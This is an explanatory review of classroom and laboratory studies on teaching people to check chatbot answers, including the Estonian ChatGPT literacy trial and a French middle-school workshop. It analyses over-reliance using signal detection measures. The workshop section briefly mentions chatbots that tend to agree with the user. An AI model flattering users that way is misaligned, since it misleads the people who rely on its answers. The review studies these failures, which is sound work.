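# Teaching people to question AI answers, with evidence from classroom studies

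## What it means to check an AI answer, and how studies measure it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer almost any question in fluent, confident prose, and some of their answers are wrong. Teachers and researchers have responded with lessons in which people probe, cross-check and refute what an AI system tells them. These range from a single workshop to a whole course, and have been taught to learners from schoolchildren to doctors. AI companies also depend on reviewers who judge AI output before anyone uses or rewards it. To find out whether the teaching works, we need to define a good check and decide how to score it.

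Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, imagines a student who asks a chatbot why a dropped ball bounces back a little lower each time. The student might get any of three replies. One, which is correct, is that some of the ball's motion energy turns into heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor, so less remains to lift it. A student who knows that energy does not vanish can see that this reply accounts for the loss and can accept it at once, since deriving it again would waste the time the chatbot saved.

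The chatbot might instead reply that each bounce uses up some of the energy. Kubsch counts this as plainly wrong, though a generous reader might call it incomplete. Either way, the student can check the reply by asking where the energy went. The reply doesn't say, so the student should reject it or ask for the missing explanation.

A wrong answer that uses correct vocabulary is harder to check. Suppose the chatbot cites the work-energy theorem and says that gravity does negative work on the ball during each ascent, so a little kinetic energy dissipates. Gravity does do negative work on a rising ball, but it does an equal amount of positive work as the ball falls. Ignoring air resistance, the ball therefore returns to the floor at the speed with which it left, so the loss must happen at the floor. A student can work this out by reasoning or by calculating the speeds. A student who doesn't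 know the physics can still notice that the explanation doesn't connect with anything they know, suspend judgement and take it to a teacher or a textbook.

Verification means testing an AI answer by reasoning, recalculating or consulting outside sources before using it. One form is lateral reading, which means leaving a text to see what other sources say about its claims and author.

Over-reliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice and neglect evidence against it. For example, a student measures the ball losing speed at the floor but still writes down the AI's claim that gravity took the energy. Counting accepted and rejected answers doesn't identify people who accept a correct answer because it sounds authoritative. They have checked nothing and will accept the next confident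 answer too. Kubsch points to a related problem with tests, which is that asking people to evaluate an answer prompts them to check it, whereas nobody prompts them in daily use.

A lesson is worth more if it leads to transfer and retention. Transfer means using a taught skill on tasks, topics or tools that the learners did not practise. If a class has learned to ask where the energy went, a question about a pendulum would be a near case of transfer, and checking a chatbot's medical advice would be a very distant one. Retention means still having the skill weeks or months later. In a trial of school lessons on health claims in Uganda, researchers tested the pupils again after a year.

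### Better judgement or a stricter habit

Scoring people only by how many wrong AI answers they accept can be misleading, because it ignores how many right answers they reject. Suppose that Ruth and Karl each judge a batch of chatbot answers. Ruth accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Karl accepts 70% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones. Karl accepts fewer wrong answers than Ruth, but he also rejects more right ones. The two are about equal in discrimination, which is how well a person tells right AI answers from wrong ones. They differ in response bias, a person's general readiness to accept or reject answers, whatever their quality.

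Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, supplies a statistic for discrimination, d' (read "d-prime"):

d' = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0, while z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The calculation gives 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 for Ruth and 0.52 − (−1.04) = 1.56 for Karl.

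The formula assumes that every answer gives the checker some impression of how sound it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but impressions of both right and wrong answers vary, following two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The checker accepts an answer if the impression is above a personal threshold, t. If the curve for wrong answers peaks at 0 and the curve for right answers peaks at d', then z of the share of wrong answers accepted is −t, and z of the share of right answers accepted is d' − t. Subtracting the first from the second cancels t and leaves d', the distance between the peaks. Ruth and Karl differ only in their thresholds, which are 0.25 for Ruth and 1.04 for Karl. A d' of 0 would mean that they accepted right and wrong answers equally often.

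Whether Ruth or Karl is the better checker depends partly on how often the chatbot is right. If 90 of 100 answers are right, Ruth misjudges 13 and Karl 28 or 29. If only half are right, Ruth misjudges 25 and Karl 22 or 23. The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital may prefer Karl because he accepts fewer wrong answers.

Researchers often test people with planted errors, which are mistakes they put into AI output on purpose. If a lesson made people like Ruth behave like Karl, their over-reliance would fall from 40% to 15%, and a test made up only of planted errors would show a large improvement. But their under-reliance would rise from 10% to 30%, and they would be no better at telling good answers from bad. Researchers can only detect this with a test that includes both right and wrong answers.

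### What people do without instruction

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran such a mixed test. They gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, at random, with a short justification each time.

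Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. That gives a d' of about 0.6, with a very low threshold for accepting advice. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, so wrong advice led some of them to miss puzzles they would have solved alone. People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% on average against 65%. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender".

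In another of their experiments, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed right advice in 67.4% of cases and wrong advice in 72.3%, showing no ability to tell them apart. Participants without a time limit did little better, following right advice in 80.3% of cases and wrong advice in 74.6%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they told right advice from wrong.

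In another online experiment, with 450 people, half could earn 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct solution and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it correctly. This second element is ground-truth feedback, which means information from a source other than the AI about whether the AI's answer was right. This group followed wrong advice 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% in the group without bonuses or feedback, and followed right advice slightly more often. So they became better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more suspicious of all advice. Because the same people got both the bonuses and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

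The habit also appears outside trick puzzles. In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) had 432 computing students at the University of Florida predict the output of 14 short Python programs, each with a recommendation from a chatbot. Eight recommendations were right and six contained planted errors. Students accepted 86% of the misleading recommendations and rejected only 2% of the correct ones. By the researchers' measure, they relied on the chatbot appropriately 61.8% of the time. A student who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have scored 57.1%. Students who rated their own AI literacy highly did not do noticeably better, as the correlation between their ratings and appropriate reliance was 0.03.

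| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, laboratory | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Shaw and Nave, online, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Shaw and Nave, online, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |
| Pitts and colleagues, Python programs | 97.6% | 86.0% | 0.9 |

The d' values are rough because they are calculated from published averages, which hide differences between people. Participants who had already reached the same answer as the chatbot also count as having accepted its advice.

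A student who cannot judge the gravity explanation does best to admit it, rather than accept or reject the explanation. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how access to a chatbot affects such admissions. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They picked details that a language model was likely to make up, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

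In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 3% of the time. When the advice appeared without being requested, the figures were 35% and 1%. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it 9.2%. Some people with AI therefore gave up answers they would otherwise have got right, in addition to guessing when they didn't know. When the researchers asked about confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

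Financial stakes helped a little. When people could win or lose ten cents on each question, they consulted the AI less often and answered more accurately. But even with a reminder before every question, they declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people with the same stakes but no AI. The improvement was much larger in the puzzle experiment with bonuses and feedback. The feedback may explain the difference, or people may have improved more because they could work out the price of a ball by reasoning, which they couldn't do with a factual question such as the colour of a turtle.

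These experiments exaggerate the danger in one respect, because chatbots in ordinary use are right far more often than the ones in the laboratory. People who have learned from experience to trust chatbots bring that sensible habit to the experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational, and that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is mostly good. Because their chatbot almost never gave right advice, their results also cannot be used to calculate d'. The researchers leave open whether teaching people how and when language models fail would help. A trial in Estonia tried a similar idea by explaining to school leavers how ChatGPT works.

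### How much causal evidence there is

To find out whether a lesson changes such habits, researchers need a comparison group, and the soundest way to form one is random assignment. A lottery decides who gets the lesson, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance. A quasi-experiment compares groups formed in some other way, such as classes whose teachers volunteered and classes whose teachers did not. If the volunteers' pupils do better, the cause may be the lesson or differences between the teachers.

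For the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review from November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a repository of 1,686 papers and found strong causal evidence in 52, about 3%. (K-12 is the American term for schooling from kindergarten to twelfth grade.) In the latest round, 201 of the 868 new papers were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. A first screening by a language model kept 97 of these, and Stanford researchers kept 32 after reading them. Most of the new studies took place in universities and colleges, and only five of the studies on students' use of AI took place in American schools. Some found that learning gains were still present three days to a week later, but the reviewers found no answer yet on whether gains last longer.

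The economist David Deming read more widely for *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) and found more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. That is still few for a technology with so many uses, and attempts to pool the research have introduced further problems. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported that all 39 existing meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others) found substantial benefits from AI in education. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious conceptual and statistical flaws. One of the underlying studies compared nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI with students who had no study sessions at all. Even with random assignment, the extra teaching alone could explain the result.

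Most of this research tests whether AI helps students learn a subject or write an essay, not whether students can be taught to catch its mistakes. One small trial in the Stanford review comes closer to testing such teaching. Islam and colleagues assigned 42 American undergraduates to answer before consulting an AI, to verify what it told them, or to use it as they liked. Students who had to answer first rated the AI as less credible than students who used it freely, while the ratings of those who verified its output did not differ significantly from the free-use group's. Credibility ratings measure how much students trusted the AI, which is closer to response bias than to discrimination.

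## Explaining how ChatGPT works: a trial with Estonian school leavers

Explaining how chatbots work might make people more careful with them. A student who knows that ChatGPT writes its answers by predicting one likely word after another may be less impressed by its confident tone. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tried this with 18- and 19-year-olds in their last year of school in Estonia, which plans to bring AI systems into its schools.

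In October 2024, the students filled in an online questionnaire that randomly assigned them one of two introductions to ChatGPT. The short one described what the chatbot can do and why it is useful, and took about a minute to read. The long one opened with the same passage, then explained next-word prediction, how to write a good prompt and where ChatGPT fails. Its readers learned that ChatGPT can get simple maths and logic problems wrong, make up facts and references, and sound just as sure when it is mistaken, and they saw screenshots of real errors. The advice they read included asking a question more than once, asking for the reasoning and checking facts elsewhere. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the text.

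Everyone then worked on eight puzzles from the Kangaroo mathematics contest, at the seventh- and eighth-grade level. Each puzzle had a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o below it. Puppart and Aru had picked four right answers and four wrong ones that looked trustworthy at first but contained errors a critical reader could find. One puzzle asked which of five objects was the heaviest, and ChatGPT's solution gave one of them a weight of minus 200 grams. Of the 36 students in the analysis, 19 accepted this solution.

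### More rejections, mostly of right answers

Students who read the long text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, and students who read the short one accepted 55.9%. In such a small trial, that difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest effect of the long text was to make students reject more of the right answers. Its readers rejected 36.8% of them, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference.

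These averages give a d' of about 0.73 for the short text and 0.37 for the long one. Extra suspicion alone would not produce such a fall. If the long text's readers had judged as well as the short text's readers and had only raised their threshold for accepting an answer, then at the point where they rejected 36.8% of the right answers, they would have accepted only about 35% of the wrong ones. Puppart and Aru also note that a general aversion to ChatGPT doesn't fit their results, since it should have reduced over-reliance too.

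These results come from 19 students who read the long text and 17 who read the short one. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for over-reliance from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, and for under-reliance from a rise of 2 points to a rise of 33. The fall in d' has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 either way, so the students' discrimination may not have changed. The paper's title is stronger than its data justify, because they don't rule out a useful reduction in over-reliance.

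Students who read the text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, perhaps because they knew those already. They took no longer than the other group to decide whether to use its answers. Across both groups, students who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru read as a sign that fast thinking leads to over-reliance. But students who took longer over the right answers also rejected more of those.

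### When the text would pay off

Half of the answers in the trial were wrong. To see what the text would do at other error rates, we can apply the students' acceptance rates to a chatbot that is wrong in a share *e* of its answers:

extra wrong decisions per 100 answers = 17.7 × (1 − e) − 7.2 × e

The first term counts the additional right answers that students reject after reading the long text, and the second counts the additional wrong answers they avoid. The two terms are equal when *e* is about 71%. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the text helps only when the chatbot is wrong more often than that.

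| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Wrong decisions per 100, short text | Wrong decisions per 100, long text | Wrong decisions per 100 if a student accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 38 | 10 |
| 30% | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 50% | 37 | 43 | 50 |
| 71% | 45 | 45 | 71 |
| 90% | 52 | 47 | 90 |

When a chatbot is wrong a tenth of the time, students who read the long text make about 15 more wrong decisions per 100. A student who accepted every answer without reading it would do better than either group. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes on puzzles like these, which further weakens the case for the text.

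Some mistakes do more harm than others. At a 10% error rate, the long text would be worth reading if accepting a wrong answer did at least 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true for a drug dose, but it is unlikely for homework.

These figures are as uncertain as the averages they are based on. The 15 extra mistakes could be anywhere from about zero to 30. The break-even point could be below 10% if the text's true effects are at the favourable ends of both confidence intervals, and there is no break-even point if the text doesn't reduce over-reliance at all. The calculations also assume that students would accept and reject answers at the same rates however accurate the chatbot had been, but people who use a mostly reliable chatbot for a while would probably come to trust it more.

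However, under-reliance does occur outside the laboratory. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students answering quiz questions with ChatGPT, found that they ignored a correct suggestion and got the question wrong in 46 of about 315 attempts, more than three times as often as they followed an incorrect one.

### Weak points in the design

Puppart and Aru invited 72 schools. Ten took part, and only 42 students finished the questionnaire. These volunteers may not resemble Estonian school leavers in general, though this alone would not bias the comparison between the two texts.

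The exclusions might have skewed the comparison. The researchers dropped five students, about a fifth of the group given the long text, because they had spent less than 30 seconds on it. There was no matching rule for the short text, which took less than a minute to read anyway, so hasty students stayed in that group. If such students tend to accept whatever the chatbot gives them, removing them only from the long-text group would make its remaining members look more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike.

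The published p-value for over-reliance, 0.236, is also odd because it matches a one-sided test, which checks only for a reduction, while the test for under-reliance was two-sided. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the text had no effect. A two-sided test for over-reliance would give about 0.47. Both values are well above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant under either test.

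The way students gave their answers matters more. They first decided whether to use ChatGPT's recommendation, and those who said no then chose from four options that excluded ChatGPT's answer. Puppart and Aru left it out so that students would engage with the recommendation instead of clicking "no" and solving every puzzle themselves. As a result, a student who rejected a right answer could not come back to it. In one puzzle, students had to work out how many ways someone can choose two non-consecutive training days a week. ChatGPT correctly answered 14, but a student who declined the recommendation and then worked out 14 could choose only 16, 12, 10 or 8.

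The long text ended with a reminder that ChatGPT is no replacement for thinking. A student who followed this advice might say no just to do the puzzle first, which would count as under-reliance in the trial. With an ordinary chatbot, the same student could solve the puzzle, see that the answers agree and lose only time, so the trial may overstate the harm. The students also saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't follow the text's advice to ask the same question twice or request ChatGPT's reasoning.

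Students rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT 69 times and then found the correct solution 22 times, or 32%, which is little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Of the 18 who rejected its answer to a puzzle about two inaccurate clocks, one solved the puzzle. Many students may have sensed that an answer was wrong without knowing the right one.

### Warnings and disclaimers with better results

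Puppart and Aru cite two earlier short texts that did better, though both were tested on simulated AI systems, not chatbots. Morrill and Noetel (2023) gave people a five-minute text on AI literacy and found less over-reliance and less under-reliance. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, warned people that an AI performs worse on data unlike those it has seen before, and this reduced over-reliance.

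Even a one-sentence reminder to check AI advice may help people question it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 Americans, recruited online, to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and to make two guesses at the number of beans or sweets in a jar. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, this group followed right advice 71% of the time and wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 66% and 56% for people who saw no reminder. The ratio of the two rates was significantly higher with the reminder (1.62) than without it (1.17).

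The reminder brought no such gain on the jar task, and it didn't significantly improve people's final answers on either task. Bo and colleagues also tested two more elaborate aids, one that highlighted words the model was unsure of and one that left people to infer the answer from the argument. Across the three aids and the various ways of scoring the jar task, they made twelve comparisons of that ratio with the control group's. Only one was significant, which would often happen by chance. On the logic questions, the two elaborate aids made people follow less wrong advice but apparently less right advice too, much as in Estonia.

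Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked whether the phrasing of a warning matters. In three experiments, people played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI labelled the first 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. People then judged 25 samples without the AI.

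In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some neither. The "20% wrong" group followed the AI's wrong labels 13% of the time, compared with 20% for the "80% correct" group and 29% for the group told neither. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group told neither, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. It did not differ significantly from the "80% correct" group, although the paper presents the results as showing that stating the risk of error works better than stating the accuracy. All three groups did about equally well where the AI was right, so the warning had no visible downside.

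The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. In the second, with 198 people, warned participants followed 17% of the wrong labels and unwarned ones about 30%. In the third, which repeated this with 243 people, the warning made almost no difference (32% against 35%). A group working without AI misjudged 4% of the same samples. Vicente and Matute still credit the warning with protecting people after the AI was switched off, because warned participants then no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while unwarned ones did. But the warning's effect has to be tested by comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they did not differ significantly.

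| Text or warning | Right advice accepted, without and with it | Wrong advice accepted, without and with it | d', without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, long text | 81%, 63% | 56%, 49% | 0.7, 0.4 |
| Bo and colleagues, reminder, logic questions | 66%, 71% | 56%, 44% | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Vicente and Matute, "20% wrong" | 95%, 93% | 29%, 13% | 2.2, 2.6 |
| Vicente and Matute, general warning, second experiment | 94%, 94% | 30%, 17% | 2.1, 2.5 |
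| Vicente and Matute, general warning, third experiment | 97%, 95% | 35%, 32% | 2.3, 2.1 |

The d' values are again rough calculations from group averages. The figures for the logic questions leave out cases where people already agreed with the advice. For the tissue samples, "right advice" means the AI's correct labels on samples with the opposite 60:40 mix, which should be about as hard to judge.

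Some attempts have backfired. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the TRR 318 research centre at Paderborn University in Germany, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau. People classified images with an AI whose advice got worse during the task. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it. A short tutorial tested in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) made no significant difference overall, but people who had underestimated their own performance did worse after it.

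### What might separate the texts that helped

The most likely difference is whether people could check an answer they found suspicious. In the tissue experiments, a warned participant only had to look at the sample and trust what they saw. In Estonia, a suspicious student had to solve a contest puzzle, and most who tried this when ChatGPT's answer was wrong failed. Knowing about AI does not replace being able to do the task. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) concluded that maths and logic skills may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning for people who work with an AI's recommendations.

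The logic questions fit this explanation less well, because people working alone got only 36% of them right, and guessing would have got 20%. But they had chosen an answer before they saw the advice, so they could compare the two, while the Estonian students saw the puzzle and ChatGPT's solution together. Alternatively, the benefit of the reminder may have been due to chance.

It may also matter whether a warning singles out some answers as riskier than others. The Estonian students read that ChatGPT makes mistakes in maths and logic, then worked on eight maths and logic puzzles, so the warning gave them as much reason to doubt the right answers as the wrong ones. Chiang and Yin's warning about unfamiliar data gave people more reason to doubt the AI in some situations than in others. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health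 questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues report a similarly selective effect among Australian adults without a university education. After a short animation or a set of images, people were less inclined to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions, but just as willing to ask it safer ones. However, that trial measured what people intended to ask, not how well they judged the replies.

Text length explains little, since Morrill and Noetel's text took about as long to read as the Estonian one. Puppart and Aru suggest that future lessons should also present ChatGPT's strengths, but both of their groups had already read a list of these. Their other suggestion, to describe the kinds of task ChatGPT does reliably, seems more promising because it would give students a reason to accept some answers and question others.

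None of these explanations has been tested directly, which would require giving the same text to people who can check the answers and people who can't. Some of the contrast may also be due to chance, since the same general warning cut the acceptance of wrong labels by about 13 percentage points in one tissue experiment and by 3 in the next, with the task unchanged. The Estonian students also had very little teaching. They read for four minutes, but didn't practise on ChatGPT's mistakes or find out which ones they had caught. By contrast, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy teaching improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

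## A two-hour workshop in a French middle school

In a French study, pupils spent two hours learning about chatbots and practising with them, compared with the four minutes the Estonian school leavers spent reading. Two days later, the French pupils solved science problems with a chatbot they could question freely. The workshop grew out of an earlier study in which some of the same researchers watched pupils use ChatGPT without training.

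### How pupils used ChatGPT without training

In *Investigating Middle School Students’ Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 an hour to solve six science problems with ChatGPT. The pupils came from four schools in south-western France. Each problem came on paper with a picture. In one, Emma wants to buy the toy whose plastic is easiest to recycle, and the picture shows three toys with different recycling symbols.

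Each sheet also suggested a prompt, or message, to type into ChatGPT. Half of the prompts were complete and half left out information needed for the answer. With the complete prompt for Emma's problem, pupils would ask which plastic code is the easiest to recycle. With the incomplete one, they would ask which of "these toys" Emma should buy, although ChatGPT couldn't see the toys. A chatbot might respond with true but general advice about recyclable plastics that doesn't settle which toy to buy. Pupils rated the suggested prompt, then used it or wrote their own. They rated each answer from ChatGPT and finally explained the solution in their own words.

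The pupils could barely tell complete prompts from incomplete ones (d' averaged 0.19), or answers that solved the problem from answers that didn't (0.07). Neither average differed significantly from zero. After an unsatisfactory answer, they rephrased the question or asked another one only 8% of the time. Prompts they wrote themselves worked better than the incomplete suggestions but worse than the complete ones. On average, the pupils solved 51% of the problems, though ChatGPT could help solve all of them if asked properly. Pupils who had felt sure of the subject beforehand still accepted poor answers.

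### What the workshop taught and how the test worked

Olivier Clerc and colleagues, most of them at the French computer science institute Inria, describe the workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. They held it at a single middle school near Bordeaux, for pupils aged 13 to 15. The workshop had three parts, according to *IA générative, société et éducation*, slides by team member Oudeyer (2025). Pupils first learned, partly from a video, how language models produce text and what they are good at. They then saw mistakes ChatGPT had made and learned why chatbots invent facts, reproduce biases and tend to agree with the user.

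The last part covered how to use chatbots well. Pupils learned to include context in a prompt, ask for step-by-step explanations, follow up on anything missing and consider whether an answer was plausible and consistent. The workshop also included a quiz, and pupils practised rewriting prompts in groups of two or three. The researchers did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which is taught in lessons on lateral reading, and did not measure whether they did.

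The test used problems from the same set as the earlier study. Each pupil had 90 minutes to solve six problems, three with complete suggested prompts and three with incomplete ones. The pupils didn't know that some prompts were deliberately incomplete. Most used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each problem, they decided whether to use the suggested prompt, judged the chatbot's answer, asked follow-up questions if they wished and wrote a solution. GPT-4o marked the solutions, after the researchers had compared its marks with human marks on about a tenth of them. A control group took the same test without the workshop.

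### More follow-up questions and slightly better solutions

| | 40 untrained pupils | 76 trained pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Incomplete prompts accepted with no follow-up | 48% | 21% |
| d' for complete and incomplete prompts | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

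The third row combines the first two. Untrained pupils used almost half of the incomplete prompts unchanged and asked no follow-up questions, while trained pupils did this with about a fifth. Trained pupils did not ask significantly more follow-up questions than untrained pupils after complete prompts, so they were not just asking more questions about everything.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Oudeyer's earlier slides, from October 2025, cover the same number of pupils but put the follow-up rates at about 39% with training and 24% without. The researchers may have counted follow-ups differently. With the slides' rates, the share of incomplete prompts that pupils used without any follow-up would be about 31% with training and 51% without, still a sizeable difference.

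When trained pupils followed up on an incomplete prompt, their solutions scored about five points higher on the 20-point scale. Clerc and colleagues found no such difference among untrained pupils, who may have asked less useful questions. But pupils chose when to follow up, so keener pupils may have both asked more questions and written better solutions.

Overall, the workshop group scored 1.1 points higher. A randomly chosen pupil from that group would outscore a randomly chosen pupil from the other group about 62% of the time. The published test, which compares the pupils' ranks, gives a p-value of 0.040. Comparing the averages gives weaker evidence of a benefit, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 points lower to 2.4 points higher.

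### Noticing a problem and doing something about it

Here, d' measures how well pupils told complete prompts from incomplete ones, not right answers from wrong ones. It was higher in the trained group, but not significantly. Clerc and colleagues conclude that the workshop mainly taught pupils what to do when they had a doubt, rather than making them much better at spotting problems. For example, an untrained pupil might notice that general advice about plastics doesn't settle which toy Emma should buy and still copy some of it down, while a trained pupil with the same doubt would type in the three recycling codes and ask again.

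The results for pupils who rejected complete prompts support this reading. Untrained pupils lost marks when they replaced a good prompt with their own, but trained pupils didn't, presumably because they wrote better replacements. Needless suspicion therefore did trained pupils little harm. In the Estonian trial, by contrast, a student who turned down a right answer could not choose it later.

The training may still have improved detection. Each pupil's d' is based on six decisions, so it is noisy. If it varied as much between pupils as in the earlier study, the difference of 0.25 between the groups has a margin of error of about ±0.3, so the true difference could be zero or twice as large as observed. Across all pupils, an increase of 1 in d' was associated with 1.76 more points on the test. At that rate, a difference of 0.25 would correspond to 0.44 points, or two-fifths of the trained group's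 advantage.

Clerc and colleagues also point out that d' significantly predicted scores among trained pupils but not among untrained ones, as if only trained pupils could use what they noticed. But the relationship between d' and scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.072), and with only 40 untrained pupils, a relationship among them was harder to detect.

Trained pupils accepted fewer incomplete prompts than the control group, and about as many complete ones. However, the difference between the workshop's effects on the two kinds of prompt was not statistically significant (p = 0.224). Some of the change may therefore have come from pupils being more willing to write their own prompts, whatever the quality of the suggested ones.

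Trained pupils judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, but mainly after complete prompts, which usually produced good answers. The pupils may have become better at recognising right answers, which reduces under-reliance, without becoming better at catching wrong ones.

### Timetables and absent pupils

The school timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so this was a quasi-experiment. The researchers didn't test the pupils' science or prompting skills beforehand. They compared the groups on a questionnaire about AI and found no significant differences, but the answers had almost no correlation with test scores (0.01). The similar answers are therefore weak evidence that the classes were equally able to begin with.

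The analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same pupil, but not for pupils being in the same class. Classmates share teachers and tend to perform alike, so 20 pupils from one class provide less information than 20 from different classes. If a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes of about 20, which would not be unusual in a school, the p-value for the difference in scores would be about 0.23 instead of 0.04. The difference in follow-up questions was much clearer (p below 0.001) and would be more likely to remain significant after such a correction.

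Of the 162 pupils, 46 are missing from the analysis. Nineteen didn't finish all the problems, and 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, which took place near the end of the school year. Those 27 were about a quarter of the workshop group. Trained pupils had to attend twice to be included, while control pupils had to attend only once. If pupils who attend regularly also do better at science, this would make the workshop look more effective than it was. But to cancel the whole gain, the 27 would have had to average about 7 out of 20, more than four points below their trained classmates. Absence alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could explain part of the workshop's gain.

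The control group had no lesson in place of the workshop. Trained pupils had been told two days earlier to improve prompts and ask follow-up questions, and may have done so because they thought the researchers expected it. Nobody tested them later or on another school subject, so retention and transfer are unknown.

Noticing a poor prompt is also very different from catching a false claim. An incomplete prompt tends to produce a vague or irrelevant answer, which a pupil can spot by comparing it with the question on the worksheet. But if the chatbot names the wrong plastic as the easiest to recycle, the answer still fits the question, and the pupil needs to know something about plastics or look it up. Pupils can also now photograph a worksheet and send it to a chatbot, so being able to describe a picture in words matters less than it did in the test.

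### Reported checking and observed checking

The workshop changed pupils' behavior but did not significantly change their questionnaire answers about AI. Readers of the long Estonian text felt better informed about ChatGPT but were no better at judging its answers. An evaluation based only on questionnaires would have favored the Estonian lesson over the workshop.

Pupils' descriptions of themselves did little to predict their results either. In the French workshop study, scores were unrelated to how pupils rated their metacognition, meaning their awareness and control of their own thinking (correlation of 0.04). Abdelghani and colleagues had found that pupils who claimed more knowledge and experience of ChatGPT were somewhat worse at judging both prompts and answers (correlations of −0.30). The two studies' results differ on whether confident pupils do worse or just no better, but neither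 gives teachers a reason to rely on what pupils say about their own skill.

Most adults in two studies said they check AI answers. According to *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of the students who used a language model for a given assignment said they verified its output by, for example, reasoning through it, running tests or searching the web. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time. Only 14 people said they always did, and 39 said never.

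Researchers see less checking when they watch people use chatbots. A user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) tracked how people used the sources that chatbots cited. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but people hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

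These figures don't prove that people exaggerate. They come from different groups, and a programmer can check a chatbot's code by running it, without clicking on anything. Someone who checks one answer in twenty can also truthfully say that they check answers some of the time. To measure the gap, researchers would have to ask people how often they check and then observe the same people at work.

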